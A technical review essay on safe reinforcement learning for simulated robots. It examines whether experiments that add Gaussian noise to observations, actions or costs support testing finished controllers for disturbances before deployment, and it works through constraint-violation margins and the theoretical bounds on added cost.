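# Testing safe reinforcement learning against observation disturbances before deployment

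## Safe reinforcement learning and what its safety guarantee covers

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. Safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) adds a second number, a safety cost that counts harm or rule-breaking, and trains the controller to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost within a limit. Researchers do most of the training and checking in simulators.

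A typical safe RL task uses Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of test tasks for safe RL, the robot is rewarded for moving forward quickly, and its safety cost rises by 1 on every step in which it breaks a speed limit. An episode, or one run of the task, lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the total cost per episode should average no more than 25. A robot trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that ignores the cost, had an average cost of about 900, so it was speeding nearly all the time. A robot trained with PPO-Lagrangian, a variant that takes the cost into account, averaged 4.9, which is safe by the usual standard, but it earned less than half as much reward.

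That standard assumes that the controller has an accurate measure of the robot's speed. In the simulator it does, because the physics engine supplies the exact value. On a real walking robot, the inertial sensor measures acceleration, as *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on teaching humanoid robots to walk, points out. Speed has to be estimated by adding up accelerations over time, which also adds up their errors. The four-legged robot in *Gait in Eight* (2025) combined its accelerometer readings with an estimate from the motion of its legs, and speed was still the hardest part of its state to estimate accurately. If the estimate is a few per cent low, a controller that has learned to walk just under the speed limit will walk just over it, and its own readings won't show the violation.

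The argument for disturbance testing is therefore that developers should corrupt a controller's observations on purpose and measure the safety cost again before the controller runs a physical system. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) recommends such tests before deployment. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) makes the stronger claim that a policy vulnerable to adversarial errors in its observations cannot count as truly safe in the physical world. The strength of the argument depends on what the test with undisturbed observations established.

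### The constrained problem

A policy is the learned rule that turns an observation into an action, and a policy that runs a machine is called a controller. Researchers usually formulate safe RL as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A CMDP consists of the system's possible states, the actions available to the policy, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward, a safety cost and a cost limit *d*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

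Take a policy π. Add up its reward over an episode, average over all the episodes it might produce, and call the result R(π). Do the same with the safety cost and call that C(π). The problem is then:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ *d*

The meaning of "safe" here depends on how cost is defined, and the definition in the walking task is fairly lenient. A cost limit of 25 over 1,000 steps lets the agent exceed the speed limit 2.5% of the time. Each step over the speed limit adds 1 to the cost, however large the excess. Algorithms also usually discount future costs during training. With the discount factor of 0.99 per step that Ji and colleagues used, a violation 100 steps ahead counts a little over a third as much as one now, although the costs they report are undiscounted sums.

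### The Lagrangian method

A popular way to solve the problem turns the limit into a price. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe the price, a multiplier written λ, as a penalty coefficient that the algorithm learns along with the policy. The quantity that the policy tries to increase becomes:

R(π) − λ (C(π) − *d*)

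Training then goes round a loop:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their safety cost.
2. Add to λ a small multiple of the average cost minus *d*, and never let λ fall below zero.
3. Adjust the policy to increase the quantity above at the new price.
4. Repeat.

Suppose the limit is 25, the average cost is 125 and the small multiple is 0.01. Then λ rises by 0.01 × (125 − 25) = 1, so each unit of safety cost cancels one more unit of reward than before. λ keeps rising while the average stays above 25, until the agent gains nothing by speeding. Once the average drops below 25, λ starts to fall.

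λ adds up past violations, so it lags behind the current one. It peaks just as the cost returns to the limit, which makes the policy overcorrect. λ then falls, and the cost drifts above the limit again. Stooke and colleagues recognised this as the behaviour of a badly tuned integral controller and added terms that respond to the current size of the violation and to its trend. This reduced the swings a good deal, but *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still reports oscillation and frequent violations with both the classical and the improved version.

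Violations during simulated training hurt nobody, but the finished policy can also exceed the limit, which matters more. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, note that with neural networks, or any other nonlinear approximation, the Lagrangian method does not guarantee that even the average cost stays within the limit. In their tests on a navigation task with a limit of 25, the final policies of two Lagrangian algorithms had average costs of 47 and 48. The walking robot's 4.9 is therefore a measurement from a particular set of simulated runs, with no theoretical guarantee.

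### Safety filters

A safety filter leaves the learned policy unchanged and checks each action before the machine carries it out. Some versions are called shields. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a monitor that decides whether the proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme that overrides the action when the monitor rejects it. Some filters switch to the fallback at the edge of the safe set, while others make the smallest change to the action that satisfies the safety condition. The safe set excludes many states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. If the system starts inside the safe set and the model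 is right, a correct filter keeps it there at every moment, which is a much stronger property than a limit on average cost. But the monitor's calculation depends on the current state, which a standard filter treats as known, though some newer designs allow for measurement error.

### What a clean result covers

Nominal safety is safety measured or proved for a policy that receives the true state. Perturbed safety is safety measured or proved under a stated disturbance of the observations. Even without a disturbance, a nominal result covers less than the word "safe" suggests.

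The safety guarantee usually applies to the average cost over episodes. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is under a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit. They found real policies like this. On a navigation task, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) had an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. A small test can also miss such episodes, since a policy that fails one time in ten has about a 35% chance of completing ten test episodes without failing.

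Some methods instead try to keep every episode within the cost budget. *Saute RL* (2022) aims to do this almost surely, meaning with probability one. On a simulated driving task, its average cost during training was 0.22, and at least 99% of its episodes had zero cost. CPO averaged about 17 on the same task, with one episode in a hundred at 73 or more. But when Tetteh and Fleming tried the idea on their navigation task, the reward collapsed and the worst episodes stayed far over the cost limit. On running tasks with a speed limit, several methods brought the worst tenth of episodes within the cost limit without a collapse in reward. Better training may therefore be able to close the gap between average and bad episodes for a robot like Walker2d, but a developer still has to look at individual episodes to know whether it has.

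A nominal result also depends on the simulator's dynamics, including its masses, friction and motors. Hsu and colleagues suggest reading any safety guarantee as a list of conditions under which a system will avoid a specified kind of failure, and they think it is a misunderstanding to expect absolute safety. That seems right, and it means that a new floor or payload can put a robot outside the guarantee's conditions without making the guarantee false. Researchers have begun to treat the move from simulator to hardware as a separate safety problem. In *SPiDR* (2025), policies trained only in simulation stayed within their constraints on two real robots and did substantially better than the alternatives.

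The last assumption is that the true state is available. Hsu and colleagues assume this through most of their review and say that most of the safe-control literature does too. They call it a simplification that is acceptable in practice in many settings. This is a fair objection to requiring disturbance tests for every system, since a machine with a precise position encoder on each joint may lose little by the assumption. Other papers are more cautious about filters in particular. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) starts from the premise that the true state is rarely available. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), which deals with robots that must keep one another in view, says that treating the estimate as the true state can lead to violations,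 because the error can be large and varies with the formation. A survey, *Physical AI* (2026), lists fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds among the things a filter needs in order to work at all.

### Where a disturbance can enter

Sensor error is one of several things that can differ between the simulator and the machine. Gu and colleagues describe the disturbances that can occur in a single step, and their benchmark suite lets a user disturb each part of the loop separately. The observation that reaches the policy may differ from the environment's state, and the action the machine executes may differ from the one the policy picked. The machine may then respond differently than the nominal model predicts, and the reward or cost that returns to the learning algorithm may be wrong.

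| Entry point | What changes | Example on a walking robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | The policy's information about the state | The speed estimate reads low |
| Action | The command on its way to the motors | A motor delivers less torque than the policy asked for |
| Dynamics | How the system responds | A heavier load, a slippery floor, a gust of wind |
| Reward or cost signal | The feedback that learning relies on | The training log misses some of the speeding |

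The last row matters only while the policy is learning, because a finished policy doesn't use the reward or the cost. The other three can all cause violations on a working machine, so a thorough developer would test each. The simulator *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) supports such tests. Users can add white noise, a sudden lasting offset or a brief spike to the observations or actions, randomize the robot's mass, or push the robot with an outside force.

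Observation errors deserve separate attention. Liu and colleagues stress that they change only the policy's input and leave the real system untouched. The task, the physics and the rule for counting violations stay the same, so any rise in the safety cost comes from actions the policy chose on bad information. Observation errors also make it harder for the policy to correct mistakes. If a gust pushes a robot off course, a policy with accurate sensors can detect the push and respond, but a policy with a false speed reading cannot detect the error unless another sensor contradicts it. If a safety filter takes its state from the same estimate as the policy, one bad sensor can corrupt the input to both.

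### In-training and post-training disturbance

Gu and colleagues distinguish in-training from post-training evaluation. In-training evaluation applies the disturbance during both training and testing, while post-training evaluation applies it only during testing, to a policy trained without it.

Engineers often add noise during training as a remedy for observation disturbances. *Safe Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation via Combined Model and Learning-based Control* (2026) describes training a policy for a four-legged robot with an arm. The policy never received the simulator's true speed, only speeds with realistic estimation errors, drawn to preserve the size of the errors and the correlations between them. A policy trained this way can learn to leave some margin for error. Good performance under the same noise then shows that the learning method copes with that noise, but it is much weaker evidence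 about a sensor that fails in some other way.

Adding noise after training tests the finished policy. The developer freezes the policy, disturbs its observations and counts the violations, and can repeat the test at several noise levels without retraining. This is closer to a pre-deployment check than adding noise during training. It suits policies trained with or without noise equally well, provided that the test includes errors that were absent from training.

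## Experiments that add Gaussian noise to safe reinforcement learning

Gu and colleagues added Gaussian noise, which is random error drawn from a normal distribution, to the observations of a simulated Walker2d robot while two safe RL algorithms were learning to control it. Both algorithms earned less reward than they did without the noise. They conclude that this result highlights "the importance of considering disturbance testing before deploying safe RL models". Judging that inference requires knowing how the two algorithms respond to trouble during training.

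### CRPO and PCRPO

Constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO), which Xu, Liang and Lan introduced in 2021, has no learned price like the λ of the Lagrangian method. It works on either the reward or the cost in each round of training, never both:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its average safety cost.
2. If the estimate is above the limit by more than a small tolerance, change the policy in the direction that lowers the cost and ignore the reward.
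3. Otherwise, change the policy in the direction that raises the reward and ignore the cost.
4. Repeat.

This method is simple and has no multiplier to tune. But a policy near the limit can swing back and forth, because a reward step pushes the cost over the limit and the next cost step loses the reward just gained.

Projection constraint-rectified policy optimisation (PCRPO), a 2024 method from a group that also included Gu, softens the switch. Well above the limit it takes only cost steps, and well below it takes only reward steps. In a narrow band around the limit it uses both. Write *g*ᵣ for the direction that raises the reward fastest and *g*꜀ for the direction that lowers the cost fastest. If the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, the two goals conflict, and a step towards one undoes some of the other. PCRPO then removes from each direction the part that opposes the other.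 For the reward direction, the calculation is:

*g*ᵣ′ = *g*ᵣ − (*g*ᵣ · *g*꜀ / ‖*g*꜀‖²) *g*꜀

It treats the cost direction the same way and takes a weighted sum of the two results. Gu and colleagues used weights of 0.4 for reward and 0.6 for cost.

Suppose *g*ᵣ = (1, 0) and *g*꜀ = (−0.6, 0.8). Adding the raw directions with those weights gives a step that makes 0.04 units of progress on reward and 0.36 on cost, so nearly all the reward progress cancels out. After the correction, the step makes about 0.26 units of progress on reward and 0.38 on cost.

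### The Walker2d experiment

At each training step, the policy received the true observation plus a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The cost limit was 0.04, with no unit given, so it can't be compared directly with Safety-Gymnasium's limit of 25 violations per episode. Each algorithm trained for 500 epochs with a batch size of 150,000, and the experiment used three random seeds. The paper reports the result in one sentence, which states that the reward performance of both algorithms fell. It doesn't state how much performance fell or mention the safety cost.

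A standard deviation of 0.3 is a lot of noise for Walker2d, because its observations include joint angles in radians, and 0.3 radians is about 17 degrees. If every entry in the observation received noise of this size, the policy's joint readings were typically off by ten degrees or more, with a new error at every step. Some loss of reward is to be expected with this much noise.

The amount of noise is also somewhat uncertain. The paper calls the second parameter of the normal distribution a variance when defining its random disturbances, but a standard deviation when reporting the experiments. If 0.3 is a variance, the standard deviation is about 0.55, which is nearly twice as much noise. The value is probably a standard deviation, since the description of the Walker2d experiment uses that term, but anyone repeating the test should check the code.

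The paper misleadingly calls the noise an "adversarial attack". Nobody chose these errors to do harm, and the noise generator had no information about the robot or its task. The paper's own ranking of test difficulty puts random noise at the easy end and adversarial disturbance at the hard end. In another of its experiments, a large language model received the current state and reward of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and returned a slightly altered state for the policy to act on. These alterations reduced PPO's reward more than uniform random noise from the same range did. The Walker2d result therefore concerns a large amount of a fairly mild type of disturbance.

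### What lost reward says about safety

The recommendation is about finished policies that met their cost limit in a simulator without noise. Gu and colleagues added noise from the start of training, so their experiment measured how well CRPO and PCRPO learn under noise. It didn't measure how noise affects a policy that learned without it.

The choice of measure is a bigger problem, because a safe RL algorithm can lose reward and remain as safe as before. This outcome is likely with CRPO. The description mentions noise only on the observations, so the algorithm presumably still received the true safety cost. If the noise made the robot break its constraint more often, the estimated cost would rise above the limit, CRPO would switch to cost-reducing steps, and the policy would learn to move more cautiously. After enough rounds, the cost would be back near the limit and the reward would be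 lower, as one would expect if the safety mechanism were working.

Unlike during training, a deployed controller's parameters are usually fixed, so if sensor noise makes it break the constraint more often, no further updates bring the cost back down. The same noise could therefore leave the cost unchanged if present during training, but raise the cost sharply if introduced only afterwards. In that case, the result from training with noise would not predict the effect of noise after deployment.

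The cost may also have risen. Noise generally makes learning harder, and an algorithm that can't find a good gait may also fail to find a safe one. But the recommendation needs evidence that the cost rose, and a report of lost reward doesn't provide it.

### Noise on the actions and the cost signal

The main text of the same paper describes two more tests on Walker2d, one adding noise to the robot's actions and the other to the safety cost that the learning algorithm received. Both used standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.3, and the noise was again present during training. CRPO's performance fell quickly, while PCRPO did better with the noise than without it. Gu and colleagues suggest that a suitable disturbance during training may improve performance overall.

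They don't explain why the two algorithms differ, but the switching rule is a plausible reason when the cost signal is noisy. CRPO compares the estimated cost with the limit, then takes a step toward only one of the two goals. When the true cost is close to the limit, a small error in the estimate can make it choose the wrong goal. PCRPO combines both goals near the limit, so the same error changes its step less. This may not be the whole explanation, because averaging over a large batch would cancel much of the noise for both algorithms. It also doesn't explain PCRPO's improvement.

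The improvement could be real, because random disturbances can push a learning policy into situations it would otherwise never visit, and practice there may make it better. The paper reports a similar finding for PPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, where training with a noisy reward and testing without noise may raise the test reward. The improvement could also be luck, since three seeds are few for an algorithm whose results vary from run to run. Either way, a test during training, where noise can help, is a poor measure of how much noise harms a working controller.

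The noisy-cost test is even less relevant to deployment, because it measures only how reliably an algorithm learns when its record of violations contains errors.

### Noise on finished policies

Gu and colleagues' best evidence for testing finished policies comes from PPO, an algorithm with no safety constraint. They trained PPO on HalfCheetah and tested it both during and after training, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.15 to its observations or its actions. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew, and it fell most when the policy had trained without noise. This directly supports the idea that training without noise hides a weakness that a later test can reveal. However, that weakness is lost reward, and the task has no separate safety cost.

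The paper doesn't always use the label "post-training" in the sense it defines. In the noisy-reward test on HalfCheetah, the part labeled "post-training" used policies trained with noise and tested without it, which is the reverse of the definition. Only the description of each test shows which design it used.

In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tested five algorithms on simulated robots, including Walker2d and HalfCheetah. They trained ten policies per algorithm on each task without noise, then added Gaussian noise to the observations at test time and plotted the total reward against the size of the noise. One of the algorithms was their own, CPPO, a version of PPO that limits the risk of very bad episodes. It requires the average reward over the worst share of episodes to stay above a threshold, and it raises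 the threshold as the policy improves.

Rewards fell as the noise grew. CPPO did clearly better than the alternatives on two of the robots, Swimmer and Hopper. The authors write that VPG, a basic method for training policies, and PG-CMDP, an earlier method for limiting risk, also "stay robust". This seems odd because neither had learned the tasks well. Without any noise, their average rewards on Walker2d were 629 and 597, while PPO earned 2,946 and CPPO 3,194.

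These policies' low rewards explain why their curves stay flat as the noise increases. Ying and colleagues prove a bound on the reward that a policy can lose to a disturbance, and the bound shrinks when the policy's best and worst situations have nearly the same value. For a policy that walks well, striding along has a much higher value than being about to fall, so a wrong action at a bad moment loses a lot of reward. A policy that barely walks can earn little reward in any situation, so noise can't reduce its reward by much.

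Suppose noise cut the PPO policy's reward in half, to about 1,470, and left the VPG policy's reward at 629. A plot showing only the change in reward would make the VPG policy look far more robust, even though the PPO policy would still earn more than twice as much reward.

Changes in safety cost under noise can mislead in the same way when the cost is already near its minimum or maximum. A walking robot that stands still never breaks a speed limit, however noisy its sensors are. The PPO policy in Safety-Gymnasium already broke the limit on about 900 of its 1,000 steps, so noise could add few violations. Both would show a flat cost curve under noise, and readers would need to see the cost itself alongside the reward to tell that the first policy is useless and the second is dangerous.

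Ying and colleagues also use "safe" differently, to mean avoiding very low rewards, and they measure no separate safety cost. Reward reflects some kinds of harm, such as a fall in Walker2d, which ends the episode early and lowers the reward. But the robot earns reward for moving forward quickly, so noise that pushed it over a speed limit could leave the reward unchanged or even raise it. The study gets the timing of the test right, and its ten policies per algorithm make it less exposed to luck than the Walker2d experiment, but without a cost measure it can't show whether a policy that met a cost limit would keep meeting it under noise.

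### Action noise in newer work

A more recent experiment, in *EpiFlow* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026), adds the noise after training and also measures safety cost, but it disturbs the actions rather than the observations. The paper describes a method for learning a controller from a fixed set of recorded data. The method estimates the highest reward that a policy can earn from each state without ever entering an unsafe one, and it trains the policy to pick actions accordingly. The experiment added Gaussian noise to each action the trained policies chose, with a standard deviation of 5%, 10% or 20% of the largest allowed action. It ran 100 episodes per setting, with five seeds, on three tasks: a boat that has to avoid obstacles in a drifting river, and HalfCheetah and Ant with speed limits.

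Scaling the noise to the range of the actions makes its size easier to interpret than a value of 0.3 alone. The safety cost rose only mildly at small and moderate noise levels. The reward fell more, but the drop was large only at the highest level. Tayal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the policies tolerate reasonable errors in carrying out their actions, although they say they didn't explicitly train the method to handle disturbances.

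That reading is partly fair, but it doesn't fit well with the method's aim. The authors reject approaches that limit average cost because even one violation is unacceptable in some applications. Without noise, their policies had a cost of zero to two decimal places on all three tasks, so any increase means that violations have appeared where there were almost none. By the paper's own standard, this matters more than the lost reward. A developer working with an average cost limit might reasonably accept the same result.

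A policy that tolerates 20% action noise in this experiment also gives no reason to expect that it will tolerate observation noise at any level. With accurate observations, a policy can correct for a motor error as it can for a gust of wind, but with noisy observations it may "correct" an error that isn't there.

Any disturbance test needs a noise-free measurement for comparison, and safe RL algorithms sometimes exceed their safety limits even without added noise. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) compares two constrained algorithms with its own method, which switches to a separate recovery controller whenever the robot's height or tilt leaves a safe region. Each fall had a cost of 1, and the limit was an average cost of 0.05 per episode. On Go1, a simulated four-legged robot, constrained policy optimisation settled at 0.96, or nearly one fall per episode. During training,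 the robot fell about twice as often with this algorithm as with unconstrained PPO. Developers who first tested this policy with noisy sensors might easily have blamed the noise for falls that also happened without it.

### The test that would support the recommendation

The experiments differ in what they disturb, when they disturb it and what they report:

| Experiment | What the noise disturbed | Noise during training? | Reported effect |
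| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gu and colleagues, CRPO and PCRPO on Walker2d | Observations | Yes | Both lost reward |
| Gu and colleagues, CRPO and PCRPO on Walker2d | Actions or cost signal | Yes | CRPO got worse, PCRPO got better |
| Gu and colleagues, PPO on HalfCheetah | Observations or actions | Tested both with and without | Reward fell, most without noise in training |
| Ying and colleagues, five algorithms | Observations | No | Reward fell as noise grew |
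| Tayal and colleagues, EpiFlow | Actions | No | Cost rose mildly, reward fell more |

None of these experiments disturbs the observations of a finished safe policy and reports what happens to its safety cost. A developer would make this measurement before deployment, and it is the evidence the recommendation most needs. The Walker2d experiment supports the recommendation only weakly. It uses the right algorithms and type of disturbance, but it adds the noise at the wrong time and its written result concerns the wrong quantity. The PPO experiment on HalfCheetah gives better support, although the paper doesn't use it for that purpose, because it shows that the noise harms policies trained on clean observations the most.

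The advice may still be right. It is easy to follow, and other researchers have measured the safety costs of trained policies under noise. Gu and colleagues could have run the missing test with their own software, which lets users apply a disturbance only during testing and includes versions of Walker2d with safety constraints. They would take CRPO policies trained without noise, keep those that meet the cost limit, add several levels of noise to their observations, and record both the safety cost and the reward.

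## How an error in the observation becomes a constraint violation

A wrong speed reading causes a speed limit violation only if it changes the policy's action and the changed action pushes the machine over the limit. How often that happens depends on the policy, the machine and how close to the limit the machine was already running.

### One control step

A single step with a faulty sensor goes as follows:

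1. The system is in a true state *s*.
2. The sensors deliver an observation ν(*s*), which may differ from *s*.
3. The policy chooses an action *a* as if ν(*s*) were the true state.
4. The system moves to a new true state *s*′, which depends on *s* and *a*.
5. If the true state breaks the constraint, the safety cost goes up.

Suppose a robot has a speed limit of 2.0 metres per second and its policy has learned to speed up below 1.95 and slow down above that speed. The robot is walking at 1.98, but the policy receives an estimate of 1.90. The policy responds to this wrong input as it learned to, speeding the robot up by 0.05 to 2.03, which breaks the limit.

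A robot actually walking at 1.90 would have taken the same action and reached 1.95, which is safe. A policy with a false reading chooses its action for the state it observes, but the result of that action depends on the true state.

If the next reading is accurate, the policy slows the robot down and the violation lasts one step. If the estimate stays 0.08 too low, the robot settles at a measured speed of 1.95, which is a true speed of 2.03, and exceeds the limit on every step. A violation can also occur after the error has ended. A drone that briefly overestimates its distance to a wall may pick up too much speed to stop in time, even if its later readings are accurate.

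Many errors don't cause a violation. At a true speed of 1.2, the same misreading doesn't change the robot's action, and even a wrong action would leave the robot far below the limit.

Liu and colleagues treat the policy π and its faulty sensor ν as a single policy, π∘ν. In state *s*, it does whatever π would do in state ν(*s*). Because π∘ν operates in the original CMDP, with the original reward and cost, anything that holds for all policies in that CMDP also holds for a policy with a faulty sensor.

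### Tempting policies

A policy is feasible if its average safety cost C(π) is within the limit *d*. The optimal policy is the feasible one with the highest reward. Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the optimal policy, and a problem tempting if it has any such policies. Most safe RL tasks are tempting. If the policy with the highest reward were also safe, developers could use ordinary reinforcement learning and ignore the cost.

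Every tempting policy breaks the cost limit. If one didn't, it would be a feasible policy with more reward than the best feasible policy, which is a contradiction. So if an observation error makes an optimal policy earn more reward, the resulting policy π∘ν is tempting and therefore unsafe. A trained policy is only roughly optimal, so if its reward rises when a developer disturbs the sensors, the increase is a warning sign but not proof that the policy is unsafe.

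The second result, Lemma 2 in the paper, is that the optimal policy of a tempting problem uses its whole cost limit, so C(π) = *d*. The proof is by contradiction. For example, if the limit is 5, a policy with a cost of 3 and a reward of 500 can't be optimal when a tempting policy has a cost of 103 and a reward of 620. Choosing between them at random at the start of each episode, with a 2% chance of the tempting policy, gives an average cost of 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 103 = 5, which is within the limit, and a higher average reward of 502.4. The same construction works whenever any of the limit is left over.

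An ordinary policy chooses its action from the current state alone, so it can't remember how the coin landed. Liu and colleagues therefore prove the lemma for an enlarged class of policies that carry this information through the episode, though they note that most environments don't need it. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves it without the enlarged class for problems with finitely many states and actions, where a policy that randomises its action in each state can match the average reward and cost of any mixture of episodes. For robots, which have continuous states, the result carries over only if the neural network can represent a policy as good as the true optimum.

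The other condition is that the lemma, like the cost limit itself, concerns only the average over episodes.

### What a fully used limit means for a disturbed policy

A policy at its cost limit becomes unsafe if a disturbance raises its average cost even slightly. This partly supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the optimal policy is vulnerable because it sits on the safety boundary, but the lemma doesn't show that a given disturbance will raise the cost. The coin-tossing policy reaches its limit through a few reckless episodes and could stay well away from danger in all the others, where a small sensor error might have no effect. An error could also make a robot safer by slowing it down.

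The lemma also describes an ideal optimum that training may not reach. Liu and colleagues' standard policies had average costs between 0 and 4.6 without disturbance, against a limit of 5. Fan and colleagues found that CRPO and a newer algorithm, ESPO, settled at costs well below the limit on a navigation task.

Fan and colleagues regard the unused part of the cost limit as wasted reward. Their algorithm raises the cost whenever it is below the limit, and earned the most reward of the three. But for a machine with imperfect sensors, the unused part is a safety margin. If algorithms get better at using up this margin, their policies will do better in a noise-free simulator but may do worse on a real robot.

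One response is to train against a stricter limit than the real one. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) works out how much stricter it should be when a policy acts on a limited history of observations. Lowering the limit by the approximation error keeps the policy within the real limit. For example, with a real limit of 25 and an approximation error of 4, a developer would train at 21. A policy trained at 23 could exceed the real limit by up to 2.

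### Why training leaves little distance from danger

A policy can stay well within its cost budget and still operate close to the physical boundary, because the usual definition of cost gives it little reason to keep its distance. A robot has a cost of zero whether it moves just under its speed limit or far below it. If going faster earns more reward, the best choice is to run as close to the limit as possible.

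*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) shows this effect with a simulated robot arm that has to reach a goal without hitting two pillars. The policy never observes the pillars and has to learn where they are from its rewards. When it was penalized only for collisions, it learned to pass within 9.6 mm of them. Adding a penalty for coming closer than 80 mm increased that distance to 47.9 mm and made the path about 19% longer.

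Hao then widened the pillars from a radius of 30 mm to 55 mm without retraining the policies. The policy with the added penalty still reached the goal safely in more than 88% of episodes, while the other policy's rate fell below 10%. The hidden error was in the pillars' size rather than in a noisy reading, but it similarly put their surfaces closer than the policy's behaviour allowed for.

When Hao raised the collision penalty by a factor of 25 to 50, only one or two training runs in ten produced a safety margin. A policy that already avoids the pillars incurs no penalty, so it has little to gain from moving further away. The same reasoning should apply to the multiplier λ in the Lagrangian method, because the cost it scales stays at zero until something goes wrong. Hao didn't test constrained algorithms, but points out that a limit on expected cost doesn't require any clearance unless the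 cost itself includes it.

Randomness in a policy's own actions can lead it to keep its distance from the constraint boundary, because otherwise it will cross the boundary by chance during training. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) found that entropy regularisation, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied, steers constrained policies towards states with more safe actions still available. This helps them withstand noise in their actions, but it may not help with observation errors. Liu and colleagues found that strengthening the regularisation gave no better protection against worst-case observation errors.

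### How much a margin helps

In a simple example, a controller keeps its measured distance from a boundary at exactly *m*, and each measurement has an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The true distance is *m* minus the error, so the controller crosses the boundary whenever the error is larger than *m*. The chance of this on any one step is Φ(−*m*/σ), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. This chance falls quickly as *m* increases.

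| Margin *m* | Chance of violation per step | Chance of at least one in 200 steps | Average number in 200 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | Nearly 100% | 100 |
| 1σ | 16% | Nearly 100% | 32 |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 99% | 4.6 |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 24% | 0.27 |
| 4σ | 0.003% | 0.6% | 0.006 |

A policy trained with perfect observations has no reason to choose a margin above zero, since at zero it collects the most reward and commits no violations. Adding any amount of noise, however small, then puts it on the wrong side half the time. (With a tiny σ, the violations would be tiny too.)

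Whether the controller with the 2σ margin counts as safe depends on the definition of safety. If the cost limit is 5 violations per 200-step episode, it narrowly passes with an average of 4.6, even though 99% of its episodes contain a violation. If the sensor's noise is 50% larger than the developer expected, the same margin equals only 1.33σ, and the average rises to 18. The 4σ controller stays far below the limit in that case, but its chance of at least one violation per episode rises from 0.6% to about 54%.

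The example leaves out the machine's dynamics. A real machine can't fully correct its position after every reading. Its inertia smooths out some of the noise, so the true distance may vary less than the example assumes. But a controller that reacts to noisy readings can start to oscillate, which adds motion that the example doesn't include.

It also assumes that each error is independent of the last. At the opposite extreme, the sensor draws one error at the start of an episode and keeps it throughout. With a 2σ margin, only 2.3% of episodes then contain a violation, but in those the controller is over the boundary on all 200 steps, so the average is still 4.6 violations per episode. A test that reports only average cost would give the same result for both sensors, although independent errors cause brief violations in almost every episode and a fixed error causes long violations in a few.

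Some safety filters include a margin for measurement error in their checks, but a learned policy has such a margin only if its training produced one.

### Bounds on the added cost

Liu and colleagues prove two upper bounds on the harm that an observation error can do. The first covers an error on a single step. Let V(*s*) be the expected discounted safety cost from state *s* onwards with accurate observations, and let Ṽ(*s*) be the same quantity when the first observation is disturbed and all later ones are accurate. Then:

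Ṽ(*s*) − V(*s*) ≤ 2*L*ε (*p*ₛ*C*ₘ + γ*C*ₘ / (1 − γ))

The second covers a whole episode in which every observation may be disturbed. It applies to any policy that meets the cost limit *d* with accurate observations:

C(π∘ν) ≤ *d* + 2*L*ε*C*ₘ (1/(1 − γ) + 4γ*L*ε/(1 − γ)²) (max *p*ₛ + γ/(1 − γ))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ε | The largest allowed difference between the observation and the true state | 0.05 |
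| *L* | How fast the policy's action probabilities can change as the observation changes | 1 |
| γ | The discount factor per step | 0.995 |
| *C*ₘ | The largest possible cost on one step | 1 |
| *p*ₛ | The highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state from *s* on the next step | 0.1 |
| max *p*ₛ | The largest *p*ₛ of any state | 0.1 |

The values of ε and γ are those that Liu and colleagues used for a simulated car, and the others are illustrative. *L* is defined using the total variation distance between two sets of action probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If a policy speeds up with probability 0.60 after one reading and 0.65 after another, and otherwise slows down, the distance is 0.05. With *L* = 1 and ε = 0.05, no allowed error can change the probabilities by a distance of more than 0.05.

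The one-step bound is 2 × 0.05 × (0.1 + 199) = 19.9. This is large for a single misreading that shifts the action probabilities by at most 5 percentage points, but it still rules out larger values, since the discounted cost could in principle reach 1/(1 − 0.995) = 200.

For the whole episode, the bound on the added cost is 0.1 × (200 + 7,960) × 199.1, or about 162,000. The discounted cost can never exceed 200, so the bound gives no information. To bring it below 200, *L*ε would have to be no more than about 0.0012, 40 times smaller than in the example. Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because the added cost goes to zero when either *L* or ε does. That limit is correct, but it doesn't make the bound accurate for errors of a realistic size.

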